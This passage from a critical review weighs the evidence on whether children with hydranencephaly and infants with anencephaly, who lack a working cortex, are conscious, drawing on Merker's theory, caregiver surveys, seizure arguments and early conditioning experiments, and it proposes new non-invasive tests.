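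Aleman and Merker's explanation involves structures below the cortex. The auditory pathway through the brainstem is intact in these children, including the part of the midbrain that analyses pitch. The optic nerve gets some of its blood from a branch of the carotid system, so the event that destroys the hemispheres can damage it too. Where the nerve survives, the midbrain may provide some sight. *Residual visual function after loss of both cerebral hemispheres in infancy* (2007) reports tests of five children. Two could fix their eyes on a target and follow it, while a third responded only to a moving face or moving stripes. All three responded only near the centre of their gaze, in an area about as wide as a fist at arm's length. The researchers attributed this remaining vision to the midbrain.

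The argument about hearing is strong. A child cannot be using auditory cortex that isn't there, and Lott and colleagues recorded normal brainstem responses to sound in a boy with no detectable cortical response. The survey answers are caregivers' impressions, but wishful thinking is unlikely to explain such a large gap between reported hearing and sight, since parents would presumably want their children to see too.

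It is much less convincing about sight. Merker attributes the children's poor sight to optic nerve damage, which would make a child see badly however healthy the occipital lobe is. Poor sight from that cause is therefore no evidence that the remnants don't work. Merker says that the condition of the optic nerves varies widely, and Pavone and colleagues say that they are often spared. In a child with good optic nerves, poor sight would suggest that the occipital remnant is dead or cut off, while good sight might come from the midbrain or the remnant. The survey can't separate these cases, because Aleman and Merker had no details of each child's brain damage beyond the diagnosis. Comparing the children's scans with their sight would help, and it looks feasible, since most of them have presumably had a scan.

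Ing and colleagues need only claim that the remnants help make the child conscious, even if they play no part in hearing. A child might process a voice entirely in the midbrain and still need a piece of frontal or occipital cortex to experience it. Cortical theorists already accept that a brain can detect and react to sounds without experiencing them. The pattern of spared and lost senses therefore rules out the auditory cortex as the source of these children's responses to sound, but other cortex could still contribute to whatever they feel.

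### The brainstem in anencephaly

In anencephaly, it is unclear whether the brainstem itself works. In *Anencephaly: Clinical determination of brain death and neuropathologic studies*, Ashwal, Peabody and colleagues (1990) examined 12 infants born alive. None had a normally formed cerebrum, the part of the brain that includes the hemispheres. All 12 moved spontaneously and had sudden startle-like jerks. Ashwal and colleagues thought brainstem neurons might explain the movements in some infants, but they found neurons "scanty or absent" even in the brainstem.

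The infants also differed a good deal. Seven could suck, gag and turn towards a touch on the cheek, reflexes that depend mainly on the pons and medulla. In nine, the pupils did not respond to light, a reflex that runs through the midbrain. It seems the lower brainstem often worked but the midbrain often did not. However, Ashwal and colleagues warn that malformed eyes and ears can make such tests misleading, and in eight infants they could not see an optic nerve. Without a working optic nerve, the pupil can't respond to light even if the midbrain is healthy.

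*Anencephaly: where do we now stand?* (1997), a review written during the debate over using these infants as organ donors, goes further and describes their brainstems as almost completely lacking even primitive functional organisation. This seems too strong for the whole brainstem, since an infant who breathes and sucks for several days must have some organisation in the pons and medulla, but it may be fair for the midbrain. The variation between infants is not surprising, because the exposed tissue wears away in the womb and some infants may lose more of it than others.

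Ashwal and colleagues conclude that the absence of cortical neurons supports the common opinion that these infants feel nothing. That follows only if experience requires a cortex, which is disputed. The shortage of neurons in the brainstem is a better reason to doubt that they feel anything, because it should also count as evidence for someone who accepts Merker's theory. On that theory, experience requires several structures in the midbrain and just above it to work together, and an infant with anencephaly may have few neurons in the midbrain and nothing above it.

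### Which children are a fair test

A fair test of whether a brainstem is enough for consciousness requires a child with no working cortex and a healthy upper brainstem. Few recorded cases clearly meet both conditions.

| Child | Cortex | Upper brainstem | Fair test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical child with hydranencephaly | Often some patches, which may or may not work | Usually intact | Only if the patches do not work |
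| The infant in the 1988 MRI report | None visible | Midbrain intact | Yes, as far as a scan can show |
| The boy with no tissue above the midbrain | None | Midbrain without the hypothalamus | A harder test than Merker's theory requires |
| Gamper's girl, whose brain pathologists examined after death | None | Midbrain present, thalamus not working | Probably the best on record |
| Typical infant with anencephaly | None that works | Few neurons, and varies between infants | No |

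Even the best cases need some caution, because a scan can miss a thin strip of tissue, and older reports often relied on CT, which shows soft tissue less well than MRI. The most useful evidence would combine a careful account of a child's behaviour with a detailed scan of the same child and, ideally, a later autopsy.

A typical child with hydranencephaly still provides some evidence, because if the child appears to be conscious, consciousness probably does not need anything like a complete cortex.

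## What doctors and parents have observed

Gamper filmed the girl he described in 1926, who had no cortex and no working thalamus. She smiled as other human babies do, and she had no leftover cortex that could explain the smile. Because humans smile and laugh differently from apes, Merker concludes from her case that the human brainstem has its own circuits for these expressions.

Merker calls the girl anencephalic, in his broad sense of the word. The title of Gamper's paper describes her condition as arhinencephaly with encephalocele, meaning that the front of her brain had not formed properly and tissue bulged out through a gap in her skull. In modern terms, she had neither anencephaly nor hydranencephaly. Gamper also called her a *Mittelhirnwesen*, a "midbrain being".

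Her case shows that a human being can smile without a cortex, but it is much weaker evidence that she was pleased. Healthy newborns smile in their sleep weeks before they smile at anyone, and few people think those smiles show amusement. A smile is better evidence of feeling if it depends on what is happening, for instance if the child smiles at one person's voice and not at another's. Later observers looked for such selective responses, mostly in children with hydranencephaly.

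Observations of infants with anencephaly are much scarcer. *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness* (Coppola, 2023) mentions one girl who lived far longer than usual. She could feed independently, and she cooed and smiled spontaneously. Her case report's first author remembered "her getting upset and being comforted by her mother". A child who survives that long has probably kept more working brainstem than most infants with anencephaly, so we can't infer much about the others from her.

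### Four children examined at home

*Consciousness in congenitally decorticate children* (Shewmon, Holmes and Byrne, 1999) describes four children with hydranencephaly. "Decorticate" means without a cortex. Alan Shewmon, a paediatric neurologist, and his colleagues examined the children at home and judged all four conscious.

Neurologists had predicted with complete certainty that each of the four children would remain in a permanent vegetative state. The people raising them still bonded with them and gave them a fairly ordinary upbringing. According to Coppola's summary, the children could tell toys apart and play with them. They enjoyed music, preferred some kinds to others, and became anxious around strangers. Shewmon and colleagues also credited them with some ability to tell things apart by sight, a sense that objects still exist when out of view, and a basic form of empathy.

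One boy was fascinated by his reflection in a mirror, though Scientific American's *Self-Awareness with a Simple Brain* notes that he may not have recognised himself. Healthy babies also enjoy mirrors long before they show any sign of recognising themselves, so his interest is evidence that he could see and that something held his attention, but not that he was self-aware.

The responses to people and music are the strongest part of this evidence. A simple startle reflex doesn't depend on who is speaking, so a child who relaxes with her mother and tenses with a stranger must have learned something about each of them. Object permanence and empathy are harder to establish. Psychologists usually test object permanence by hiding a toy and watching whether the infant searches for it, which a child with severe cerebral palsy can hardly do.

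All four children had small remnants of cortex, so they are not a fair test of what a brainstem can do alone. Shewmon and colleagues presumably chose them because they seemed to contradict the prognosis. If so, we can't use the result of four out of four to estimate how many children with hydranencephaly are like them.

A girl with no visible cortex comes closer to a fair test. Coppola wrote to the doctors of a three-year-old with hydranencephaly, apparently the girl from Catania, and the senior author of her case report confirmed that she had no cortex left. The report describes severe delay and a flat, slow EEG. But a clinician who had seen her told Coppola that she was not vegetative, and another said that she "definitely felt emotions". She was still alive in 2019, when she must have been about nine. She recognised her mother's voice, fixed her gaze on things, cried and laughed. She seemed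 to feel pain but could not locate its source. The clinicians also thought she played with her mother with some intention, rather than merely reacting. These are doctors' impressions, passed on in private correspondence, but they are hard to dismiss because the doctors had no obvious reason to be sentimental about her.

### Merker's week with five families

In October 2004 Merker joined five families for a week in Florida that included long visits to Disney World. Each family had a child with hydranencephaly, aged between ten months and five years. Bower says in *Consciousness in the Raw*, a Science News article about the trip, that each child was born without roughly 80% of the brain. Merker followed the children through the week's public and private events and recorded four hours of video.

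He saw the children turn towards sounds and, less readily, towards conspicuous sights. They smiled and laughed when pleased, and fussed, cried or arched their backs when they disliked something. As a familiar adult built up a game, a child could go from smiling to giggling to laughing with great excitement. The children had favourite toys, tunes and videos, and some seemed to expect them at the usual time of day.

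Some children also acted on their surroundings. They kicked at trinkets hanging in a special frame to make a noise, or used switches to start a favourite toy, and showed pleasure or excitement as they did. Merker thinks this matters because the child seems to connect an event, an action and an emotion, and he theorizes that the upper brainstem makes such connections. But a child who kicks often will sometimes hit the trinkets by accident. To show that the child has learned the connection, someone would have to compare the number of kicks with and without the trinkets in place, and the learning experiments with infants use controls of that sort.

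Since February 2003, Merker had also read more than 26,000 messages that parents sent to one another in the internet support group, and had saved about 1,200 that contained informative observations or revealing incidents. This was a sensible way to collect examples, but it favours striking moments over ordinary days, and he does not say how many messages came from parents who saw no response.

He has a plausible explanation for why hospital doctors often form a different impression. They see these children mostly during the medical emergencies of the first year. Once drugs and surgery have brought the emergencies under control, a child tends to stabilise and can become much more responsive, but by then the family has less reason to be in hospital.

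Merker calls his account an "impression", and it should be treated as one. He was a single observer whose theory predicted what he saw, and there is no sign that anyone independent rated the videos. Other brainstem theorists still rely on his account. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms, for example, quotes it at length in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*.

### The survey of caregivers

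Five children are too few to show what most children with hydranencephaly are like, so Aleman and Merker surveyed caregivers. Aleman ran the survey online from March 2006 to the end of May 2007 and recruited through the support group and a related website. About 200 families, mostly in the United States, used these forums, and 108 caregivers took part after repeated invitations. Most of the 408 questions were practical questions about health, medicines and equipment. The published results cover 106 questions that might bear on whether the child was conscious. Fifty-three of these had yes-or-no answers, and most of the rest asked the caregiver to explain the answer, for example by describing how the child showed recognition.

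Aleman and Merker used the gap between the percentages of yes and no answers to decide how confident to be that the caregivers' majority answer described children with hydranencephaly in general. They had high confidence if the gap was 75 points or more, which means at least 87.5% of caregivers gave the same answer. They had fair confidence if the gap was 50 to 75 points and low confidence if it was 25 to 50 points. They drew no conclusion from smaller gaps.

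| Question about the child | Caregivers who answered | Yes | Confidence by the authors' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aware of his or her surroundings? | 97 | 81% | Fair |
| Knows a family member from a stranger? | 94 | 83% | Fair |
| Smiles? | 95 | 89% | High |
| Feels pain? | 92 | 96% | High |
| Ever seen to turn to, touch or rub a part that hurt? | 90 | 9% | High (for "no") |
| Uses any words meaningfully? | 92 | 14% | Fair (for "no") |
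| Responds selectively to his or her own name? | 90 | 66% | Low |

The researchers used the answers with high or fair agreement to describe a typical child. The child is aware of the surroundings, tells family from strangers mainly by voice, smiles and cries, and reacts to pain without doing anything about its source. The description also says the child responds to his or her own name, but only two thirds of caregivers reported this, too few to include it under the researchers' own rule.

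In written answers, 70 of the 85 caregivers who described how their child showed pain mentioned crying in some form. One caregiver wrote that a boy smiled at familiar voices but not at strangers' voices. Another described a boy who squealed in the living room until the family came out of the kitchen to talk to him. Of the 55 caregivers who described when their child was most likely to call for attention, 31 named social situations such as being left alone, and 11 named bodily needs such as hunger. Asked about the child's general mood, 58 of 98 caregivers chose "happy", 25 "quiet" and 13 "irritable", and two could not tell.

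The sample has obvious problems. The caregivers were volunteers, and Aleman recruited them through a group she had founded. Parents whose child never responded to anything may have been less likely to join the group or to finish the 408-question survey. Twenty-nine of the children had died, so their caregivers answered from memory. Aleman and Merker write that they have no reason to think the sample unrepresentative, which seems too optimistic. Their thresholds don't solve these problems, because they measure agreement between caregivers, and caregivers with the same hopes may give similar answers.

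There was also no comparison group, such as parents answering the same questions about a child whom every doctor considered vegetative. If 80% of those parents also said their child was aware, the survey would be very weak evidence of awareness.

Aleman and Merker reply that the answers contain evidence against wishful thinking. Caregivers were asked whether they had *ever* seen their child touch a part of the body that hurt. A parent inclined to exaggerate could easily have said yes, but 91% said no. Another 87% had never seen their child peer round an obstacle to look at something, and 74% said their child did not give hugs or kisses. Caregivers also reported that the children heard well and saw poorly, which fits the anatomy.

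These checks are good evidence that the caregivers were not exaggerating everything. Their reports are also more credible because 19% said their child was not aware of his or her surroundings, which can't be easy for a parent to write. But the checks mostly cover visible movements, such as rubbing a sore knee, which leave little room for interpretation. Whether a child knows her father is a matter of judgement, and a parent who reports movements accurately could still overestimate what the child recognises.

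Some of the results suggest that this happened. Ninety-one per cent of caregivers said that their child knew the immediate family, but only 77% said that the child showed recognition of something or someone. The same number of caregivers answered both questions. If they were largely the same people, about one in seven said that their child knew the family but did not report that the child showed any recognition.

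The answers about words are puzzling too. Caregivers said that 13 of the 92 children (14 per cent) used words meaningfully. Some parents may have mistaken babble for words, or these children may have kept far more cortex than the others or had a milder condition. Aleman and Merker could not tell, because they had no scans to match with the answers.

The survey also helps explain why doctors and parents disagree. Seventy-five caregivers described how their child behaved differently with strangers, and 60% of them mentioned inhibition, avoidance or distress. One said that a girl touched by a stranger would either scream or withdraw as if asleep. A neurologist who meets such a child for twenty minutes in a clinic might therefore see no response. This also makes the claims hard to check, since the people who see the behaviour are the ones who love the child. Researchers could test the claims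 by filming children at home, then showing the recordings without sound to people who don't know whether a relative or a stranger is speaking, and asking them to guess from the child's face. Nobody appears to have done this.

### The argument from absence seizures

Many of these children have spells in which they stare blankly and stop responding. Merker quotes a parent describing a child in one of these spells: "she is off talking with the angels". Sixty per cent of 101 caregivers in the survey reported such spells, lasting from seconds to minutes. Of the 61 who said whether they could easily tell when the child was back, 53 said they could, by noticing blinking, looking around, or a return to play.

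The spells look like absence seizures, a form of epilepsy in which a person briefly loses consciousness, usually without falling. The person stares and stops responding, sometimes carries on with an automatic action, and then resumes the earlier activity with no memory of the gap. Merker considers these seizures strong evidence that the children are conscious. He and Aleman argue that a child must have been conscious to lose consciousness, and that because the child is not asleep during a seizure, the state that returns afterwards can only be consciousness.

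As it stands, the argument from absence seizures assumes what it is meant to show, that children with hydranencephaly are conscious. Doctors can be confident that an absence seizure interrupts consciousness in other patients because those patients can say afterwards that they missed something, which children with hydranencephaly can't do. Their parents see the child stop responding and then start again. A creature that responded without experiencing anything could do the same, just as a computer can freeze and recover.

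The diagnosis is also unconfirmed. Doctors identify an absence seizure by its EEG pattern, in which a spike followed by a slow wave repeats about three times a second, beginning on both sides of the head at once. Aleman and Merker acknowledge that nobody has studied these seizures physiologically in hydranencephaly. Some of the staring spells could be other kinds of seizure, or drowsiness.

A better version of the argument starts from the work of neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper. In 1954 they summarised their experience of 750 epilepsy operations on awake patients. By stimulating the cortex, they had accidentally set off nearly every kind of seizure, but never the complete electrical pattern of an absence seizure. They concluded that absence seizures start in a central system in the upper brainstem and that consciousness depends on this system. Later research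 has qualified their account, but Merker says the upper brainstem's involvement is still well supported.

If a seizure can switch off the same system in a child without a cortex, the child should stop playing and stop turning to voices during the seizure but keep simple reflexes, such as blinking when something touches the eye. A parent could film a seizure on a phone while a doctor tests the blink with a wisp of cotton. If the prediction held, it would show that the child's richer responses depend on a system whose failure makes other people unconscious. A cortical theorist could still reply that in other people the failure causes unconsciousness only by disrupting the cortex. But the result would at least show that these children's responses are not all reflexes of the same kind.

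### The vegetative label

In 1994, the Multi-Society Task Force named hydranencephaly as an example of the vegetative state. *Medical aspects of the persistent vegetative state*, which sets out the group's definitions, lists three kinds of disorder that can cause the condition: acute brain injuries, degenerative or metabolic diseases, and severe congenital malformations of the nervous system.

*Preserved Consciousness in the Absence of a Cerebral Cortex* (Kawkabani, 2018) quotes the Task Force's seven diagnostic criteria. Three concern signs of a mind. The patient must show no awareness of self or surroundings and be unable to interact with others, must make no "sustained, reproducible, purposeful, or voluntary" response to sights, sounds, touch or pain, and must show no sign of understanding or using language. The other four cover sleep-wake cycles, incontinence, reflexes and the basic functions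 that keep the body alive.

If the caregivers are right, many children with hydranencephaly don't meet these criteria. One child in the survey smiled with his grandmother, laughed for his mother and searched with his eyes for his teacher, which would ordinarily count as interaction. Someone could dispute whether these responses were purposeful, since patients in a vegetative state sometimes smile, cry or grimace. But neurologists discount those behaviors as signs of awareness when they happen without a relevant trigger, and a response that reliably depends on who is in the room is different. Aleman and Merker therefore seem right that the vegetative label doesn't fit the typical child in their survey, though it may fit some others, such as those whose caregivers said they were unaware.

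Merker mainly objects to how doctors diagnose a vegetative state in these children. He thinks they should test each child's responses in good conditions, regardless of how much cortex the child has. Scientific American reports that doctors often still classify these children as vegetative because they lack a cortex. Coppola writes in an article for RNZ (2025) that medical textbooks would lead one to expect a permanent vegetative state.

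Coppola describes a 32-year-old woman with hydranencephaly who groaned, looked joyful when she heard music, and had normal brainstem responses to sound. In her case report, she was compared to a minimally conscious patient, meaning someone with slight but definite signs of awareness. She was still diagnosed as being in a persistent vegetative state, and no behaviour could have changed that diagnosis because it rested on the premise that "in absence of cerebral hemispheres there can be no consciousness".

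She is probably the woman Aleman and Merker mention as fitting the vegetative state well. They point out that she lived in an institution, and contrast her passivity with the liveliness of children at home. Their explanation comes from Shewmon and colleagues, who argued in 1999 that diagnosing a child as vegetative can cause the child to become so. A neurologist tells the parents that their child will never be aware of anything. The parents believe it, so the child gets less talk, play and company than other children. As a result, the child doesn't develop even the limited abilities that were possible, and when the neurologist next examines the child and finds no response, the prognosis seems to have been correct.

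Neglect may explain why some of these children are unresponsive, since it harms children with healthy brains too. Shewmon's four cases show that a confident prognosis can be wrong, but they don't establish that neglect causes unresponsiveness, because the cause could run the other way. Parents may be more likely to give up a child who never responds to them, since it is easier to bond with a baby who smiles back. Children at home would then be more responsive than children in institutions even if care made no difference. Following children who moved from an institution to a family, to see whether they changed, would provide better evidence. Without it, supporters of the idea may count every responsive child as evidence of consciousness and every unresponsive one as evidence of neglect.

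According to Coppola's summary, Shewmon and colleagues also argue that scientists who study animal behaviour would readily credit these children with basic experiences such as pain if the children belonged to another species. Many probably would. But people infer pain in a dog partly because its brain is similar to their own, and a cortical theorist will say that this similarity is missing in these children.

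### Responding and experiencing

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini accepts most of what the parents report but doubts that it settles whether the children are phenomenally conscious, in Block's sense. In his blog post *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?*, he calls the evidence "overwhelming" that children with hydranencephaly are creature conscious, meaning that they sleep and wake, respond appropriately to some things, and express emotions and preferences. It is hard to tell whether they are also phenomenally conscious, because they can't describe what they feel.

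Piccinini suggested checking whether these children's sleep has phases like REM and non-REM sleep. People dream most vividly in REM sleep, when their eyes move rapidly, so he would take such phases as evidence of experience. Lynne Trease, whose eight-year-old daughter Nikki had hydranencephaly, wrote to him that she often saw Nikki's eyes moving rapidly during sleep. Piccinini replied that if she was right, the burden of proof would begin to shift to people who deny that the children have experiences.

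The test is weaker than he thought. Nigel Pedersen commented on the post that doctors identify REM sleep by EEG and loss of muscle tone as well as eye movements, and that these children's EEG is very abnormal. A more basic problem is that the pons generates REM sleep, so a child with an intact brainstem should have some version of it whether or not the child dreams. Researchers could still record it, and *Clinical aspects, neuroimaging and electrophysiological behavior of hydranencephaly* covers the sleep of its four patients, but the recordings would not show which theory is right.

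Pedersen also questioned how much the behaviour proves. He wrote that babies with anencephaly smile, cry, startle at sounds, reject unpleasant food and become agitated when hungry, yet he found it "quite clear" that they are not conscious, because they never develop language, higher thought or an understanding of other minds. This reason is poor, since it would also rule out healthy newborns. But his examples do show that crying and smiling aren't enough to establish consciousness, unless one accepts that babies with anencephaly are conscious too.

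Piccinini's *Consciousness in Children without Cerebral Cortex* includes a reply from Diana Wrisley, a computer engineer who helped raise her granddaughter Kirsten. Kirsten had hydranencephaly and died in 2006, aged four. Wrisley found Piccinini's view of Merker's work "educational and disappointing" and told him he had ignored reality. By her account, Kirsten had no cortex and poor midbrain function, but learned to colour, communicate and say two words, and showed love. Wrisley took such responses as proof of voluntary control. She suggested that a child who never had connections to a cortex might learn to use the brainstem in ways that an adult who had lost them could not. She also asked how emotion could exist without consciousness.

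If emotion means behaviour such as crying, smiling and clinging to a familiar person, LeDoux would say that circuits below the cortex produce it without any feeling. If it means the feeling itself, it requires consciousness, and Piccinini was asking whether Kirsten had emotions in that sense. Her learning is harder to explain without consciousness. Learning to use a word or to colour is more flexible than smiling, and most people would want a good reason before calling it unconscious.

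If Kirsten's midbrain really worked poorly, as the letter reports, her abilities are as surprising under Merker's theory as under the cortical ones. The most likely explanation may be that more of her brain was working than her family had understood.

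## Learning and orienting experiments with infants who lack a cortex

Kirsten's family saw her learn two words, but nobody could rule out other explanations. Between 1971 and 1983, a handful of researchers ran controlled tests on infants without a cortex, usually one or two at a time. They tested whether the infants could tell tastes or sounds apart and whether they could learn that one event follows another. The experiments are old and very small, but better controlled than the observations parents and doctors have made at home.

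### Faces made at sweet and bitter tastes

In *Taste-acceptance and taste-aversion reflected by behavioral manifestations in man and animals* (1997), Jacob Steiner describes giving people small amounts of flavoured water and watching their faces. Plain water produced a few quick swallows. Sugar made people lick or smack their lips, often with a fleeting smile, and then relax. Citric acid made them wrinkle their noses, blink and purse their lips. Quinine, which is very bitter, made them shut their eyes tightly, turn down the corners of their mouths and gape, and sometimes retch. Their reactions depended much more on the kind of taste than on its strength. Healthy newborns made the same faces between three and ten hours after birth, before their first feed.

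Steiner then tested newborns with anencephaly and hydranencephaly, also before their first feed, and they made the same faces as the healthy newborns. He first reported this in *The gustofacial response* (1973). In later tests, food smells produced similar expressions, including in one newborn with hydranencephaly.

These tests are good evidence that the brainstem can sort tastes and produce a matching expression without the cortex. Surviving cortex might explain the result in hydranencephaly, but not in anencephaly, where no working cortex remains. It is less clear that the infants liked the sugar. Steiner called the response a reflex and assumed that a taste becomes a feeling only when the signal reaches the cortex. He thought the words "pleasure" and "displeasure" might mislead, and suggested that a taste could just signal "acceptable" or "to be avoided".

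Two observers who scored healthy adults' faces without knowing the stimulus largely agreed with the adults' own ratings of how pleasant each taste or smell was. But patients with depression made much weaker "acceptance" faces at sweet tastes, although they could still rate those tastes adequately, so their faces showed less than they reported. A cortical theorist thinks the infants had the opposite mismatch, making expressions without feeling anything, and Steiner's studies don't rule that out. His group also found that a freshwater prawn reacts differently to different tastes, and few people would conclude from this alone that prawns enjoy their food.

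### Noticing a sound, and getting used to it

When a door opens in a quiet room, people tend to stop what they are doing and turn towards it, and their hearts slow for a few seconds. Physiologists call this orienting, and Pavlov called it the "What is it?" reflex. A sudden or painful event usually makes the heart speed up instead. Researchers can therefore use heart rate to guess whether an infant is attending to something or defending itself, even if the infant can barely move. Heart rate has long been used this way in adults, and early researchers found that its size and direction of change differed between stimuli that provoked different emotions (Reynolds and Richards, 2018, *Infant Heart Rate*).

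Habituation is a decline in the response to a repeated stimulus, as when people stop turning towards a door that keeps opening. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, add that a decline caused by tired muscles or senses does not count. A common check is to change the stimulus. An infant who has stopped responding to one sound but responds to a new one was not simply tired, and must have told the two sounds apart.

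Yvonne Brackbill tested an infant with anencephaly in 1971. The infant oriented to sounds but did not habituate to them as healthy infants do, which suggested that the cortex is needed to suppress orienting but not to start it. In 1978, Frances Graham and her colleagues reported in *Science* that the heart of another infant with anencephaly slowed in response to sounds. They called the response precocious because healthy infants of the same age do not usually show it.

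A healthy newborn's immature forebrain may interfere with orienting by the brainstem, which could explain why an infant with most of the brain missing would be ahead of a healthy one. Differences in movement may also explain it. Pomerleau-Malcuit, Malcuit and Clifton (1975), in *An Attempt to Elicit Cardiac Orienting and Defense Responses in the Newborn*, stroked healthy newborns near the mouth and pinched their earlobes, eight times each. The babies' hearts sped up in response to both when the babies also moved. If Graham's infant moved less than a healthy baby does, there would have been less speeding up to hide the slowing of its heart.

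Habituation by itself is very weak evidence of experience. Hydra, a tiny freshwater animal with a net of nerve cells and no brain, also habituates. According to *On being a Hydra with, and without, a nervous system*, Wagner observed in 1905 that a Hydra stopped contracting after repeated touches. About fifty years later, Rushforth and colleagues showed that the animals were not just exhausted, because they contracted again when the stimulus was switched to light. Habituation in an animal with no brain also makes Brackbill's interpretation doubtful, because the infant's failure to habituate may have come from a damaged brainstem and not from the missing cortex.

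### Learning that one event follows another

In classical conditioning, an animal or person learns that one event predicts another. Pavlov's dogs heard a sound before each feeding and began to salivate at the sound. A proper test needs a control group that receives the same events with no connection between them, because puffs of air to the face, for example, might make anyone more easily startled by sounds in general.

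Tarullo and colleagues (2016) ran such a test on sleeping newborns with healthy brains. One group heard a tone paired with a puff of air at the eye, while a control group of 17 received unpaired tones and puffs. The first group learned to move their eyelids when they heard the tone alone, and the control group rarely did. Newborns can therefore learn this kind of link while asleep, so learning one does not even show that an infant was awake.

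*Associative learning in premature hydranencephalic and normal twins* (Tuber, Berntson and colleagues, 1980) reports the best learning experiment with an infant who lacked a cortex. The researchers repeatedly paired two stimuli for a premature infant with hydranencephaly and the infant's healthy twin, then began to leave out the second stimulus. Both infants showed an orienting response in their heart rate when the second stimulus was missing.

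This is a clever design because a reflex needs a trigger, so to respond to a missing event, the infant's nervous system must have stored the fact that the event was due. The healthy twin was an unusually good comparison because the two infants were the same age and equally premature. In 1983 Berntson, Tuber and colleagues published further evidence of associative learning in what they called the decerebrate human, meaning one without a working cerebrum. The second report makes it less likely that the first was a fluke, though both came from the same group.

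Deiker and Bruno (1976) studied a different kind of learning, in which someone's own action brings a reward. *Sensory Reinforcement of Eyeblink Rate in a Decorticate Human* concerns using a sensation to reward a person without a cortex for blinking. Learning from rewards can also happen without awareness, although it sounds closer to wanting something. In a similar experiment, healthy adults learned to blink for a reward signal even if they had not noticed the connection between the two.

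Learning can also change parts of the nervous system where people don't usually locate experience. *Memory traces in primate spinal cord produced by operant conditioning of H-reflex* describes monkeys that earned rewards by changing the strength of a simple leg reflex, and the training altered their spinal cords. The monkeys had whole brains during the training, so their spinal cords did not learn unaided. Even so, not every lasting, learned change is a sign that the tissue involved feels something.

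### Conditioning across a gap

Some researchers think that one type of conditioning is a better marker of consciousness. It depends on timing:

- In delay conditioning, the tone is still sounding when the puff of air arrives. The cerebellum and brainstem can do most of the work, and healthy people can learn the link without noticing it.
- In trace conditioning, the tone stops and there is a short silence before the puff. The brain has to hold on to the tone across the gap, and adults who learn the link can usually say what predicted the puff.

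Bekinschtein, Shalom and colleagues (2009) used the second type in *Classical conditioning in the vegetative and minimally conscious state*. They played tones to patients with severe brain injuries, blew a puff of air at the eye after a pause following each tone, and recorded activity in the muscles around the eye. Some patients learned to expect the puff, including some diagnosed as vegetative. Healthy volunteers under general anaesthetic did not. Joseph Giacino, a neuropsychologist who was not involved, told The Scientist in *Can unresponsive brains learn* that the study was strong evidence of "an active, selective learning process". Scientific American's *Conditional Consciousness* describes the learning as a sign of consciousness in patients who had failed other tests, and as a predictor of recovery.

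Monti (2012) is more cautious. He reviews twenty years of brain imaging and accepts that patients in a vegetative state can keep some language processing and learning, but he thinks these may come from pieces of cortex that still work but are cut off from one another. Others doubt that a gap between stimuli is enough to rule out unconscious learning. One group made the task harder by using sequences of piano notes to signal either a pleasant fanfare or a burst of noise.

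The infants without a cortex learned to link two paired stimuli. Nobody has shown that such an infant can do the harder task of linking stimuli separated by a gap in time. The twin experiment comes fairly close, since the infant's brain had to keep track of when the second stimulus was due. But the cerebellum can time short intervals like this in ordinary delay conditioning, and children with hydranencephaly usually have a cerebellum.

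A trace conditioning test would still be worth running, although we could conclude very little from a failure. Trace conditioning normally depends on the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory, and adults with damage there can have great trouble with it even though they are obviously conscious. A child with hydranencephaly who failed the test might have a poor memory but still experience the tone. Success would be more interesting, because supporters of cortical theories would have to say either that some cortex was working or that trace conditioning is a worse marker of consciousness than they thought.

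### How far one or two infants can take the argument

The twin with hydranencephaly shows that an infant without a cortex can learn. Steiner's newborns show that the brainstem can discriminate between tastes, and Graham's infant shows that it can pick out a sound to attend to. It is therefore wrong to describe all these children as having only fixed reflexes.

The experiments can't show how many of these infants could do the same, which matters most in anencephaly because those infants vary so much. Seven of the 12 infants whom Ashwal and colleagues examined had no response to sound and no Moro reflex (throwing the arms out when startled), so a heart-rate experiment with sounds would probably have failed in more than half of them. Neurological function was also slightly depressed in the first several days of life, and responses later became easier to elicit and lasted longer. A researcher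 who tested an infant on the first day could therefore get a different result from one who waited a week, if the infant lived that long. The published cases are probably also a biased sample, because researchers are more likely to test infants who seem responsive and journals are more likely to publish surprising successes.

In *The Use of Anencephalic Neonates as Organ Donors* (1994), the American Medical Association assumed that these newborns "lack any degree of consciousness". The experiments don't refute this, since none of them measured experience, but they should have made the association less confident. According to *Anencephaly: where do we now stand?*, the association later called for research into possible consciousness in these infants.

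Merker thinks that the upper brainstem combines information about the world with the body's needs to choose the next action. His theory would have been in serious trouble if the experiments had shown that the brainstem was incapable of any learning or discrimination, but the results were consistent with it. They are also consistent with the cortical theories, which allow for a great deal of unconscious learning, so they don't favour either side by much.

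### A better experiment

Nobody seems to have run a controlled learning experiment with these children since 1983. Merker called the subject "woefully underexplored" in 2007, and that description is still fair. Heart-rate monitors and video cameras are now cheap, so the obstacles are probably a lack of interest and the difficulty of finding enough families.

The best candidates would be children with hydranencephaly who are past the medical emergencies of the first year. They should be tested at home by someone they know. Infants with anencephaly usually have only hours to live, and it is hard to justify taking any of that time from their parents. The signals should be sounds, because children with hydranencephaly generally hear better than they see. Some can follow a moving target, but *Absence of subcortical pathway optokinetic eye movements in an infant* describes a five-month-old, blind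 from damage to the cortex after a loss of oxygen, whose eyes did not track a large, high-contrast moving pattern.

Instead of a puff of air, the researchers could use something the child seems to like, such as a recording of the mother's voice. The voice would follow one tone and nothing would follow another, with the tones swapped for half of the children. In some sessions the tone would overlap with the voice, and in others a second or so of silence would separate them. The researchers would record heart rate and film the child's face, and people who did not know which tone was playing would score the films. Healthy babies would be one comparison group, and children with severe cerebral palsy but an intact cortex, who have similar trouble moving, would be another.

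A second test could check whether the children can learn to work a switch, as Merker's observations in Florida suggest. In some sessions, pressing the switch would play a favourite song. In others, the same songs would play at the same rate whatever the child did. A child who pressed more often when the switch controlled the music would have learned that pressing works, and would not just be excited by the music.

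Neither test hurts the child, and a session can stop as soon as the child seems upset. The child might also benefit, since a family that knows their daughter can work a switch can use it to let her make choices. The researchers should publish each child's scan with the results, which earlier experimenters could not do in nearly as much detail. If children with no visible cortex learned across a gap as well as children with large remnants, it would be hard to keep attributing the learning to the remnants.

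## Evidence from animals and from adults with brain damage

Controlled tests of infants without a cortex are rare, but physiologists have been removing the cortex from animals since the nineteenth century. Neurologists have seen many adults who lost part of the brain to surgery, stroke or injury. Neither group closely resembles children with hydranencephaly, but researchers can choose which tissue to remove from an animal, and adults can often say what they feel.

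### Animals without a cortex

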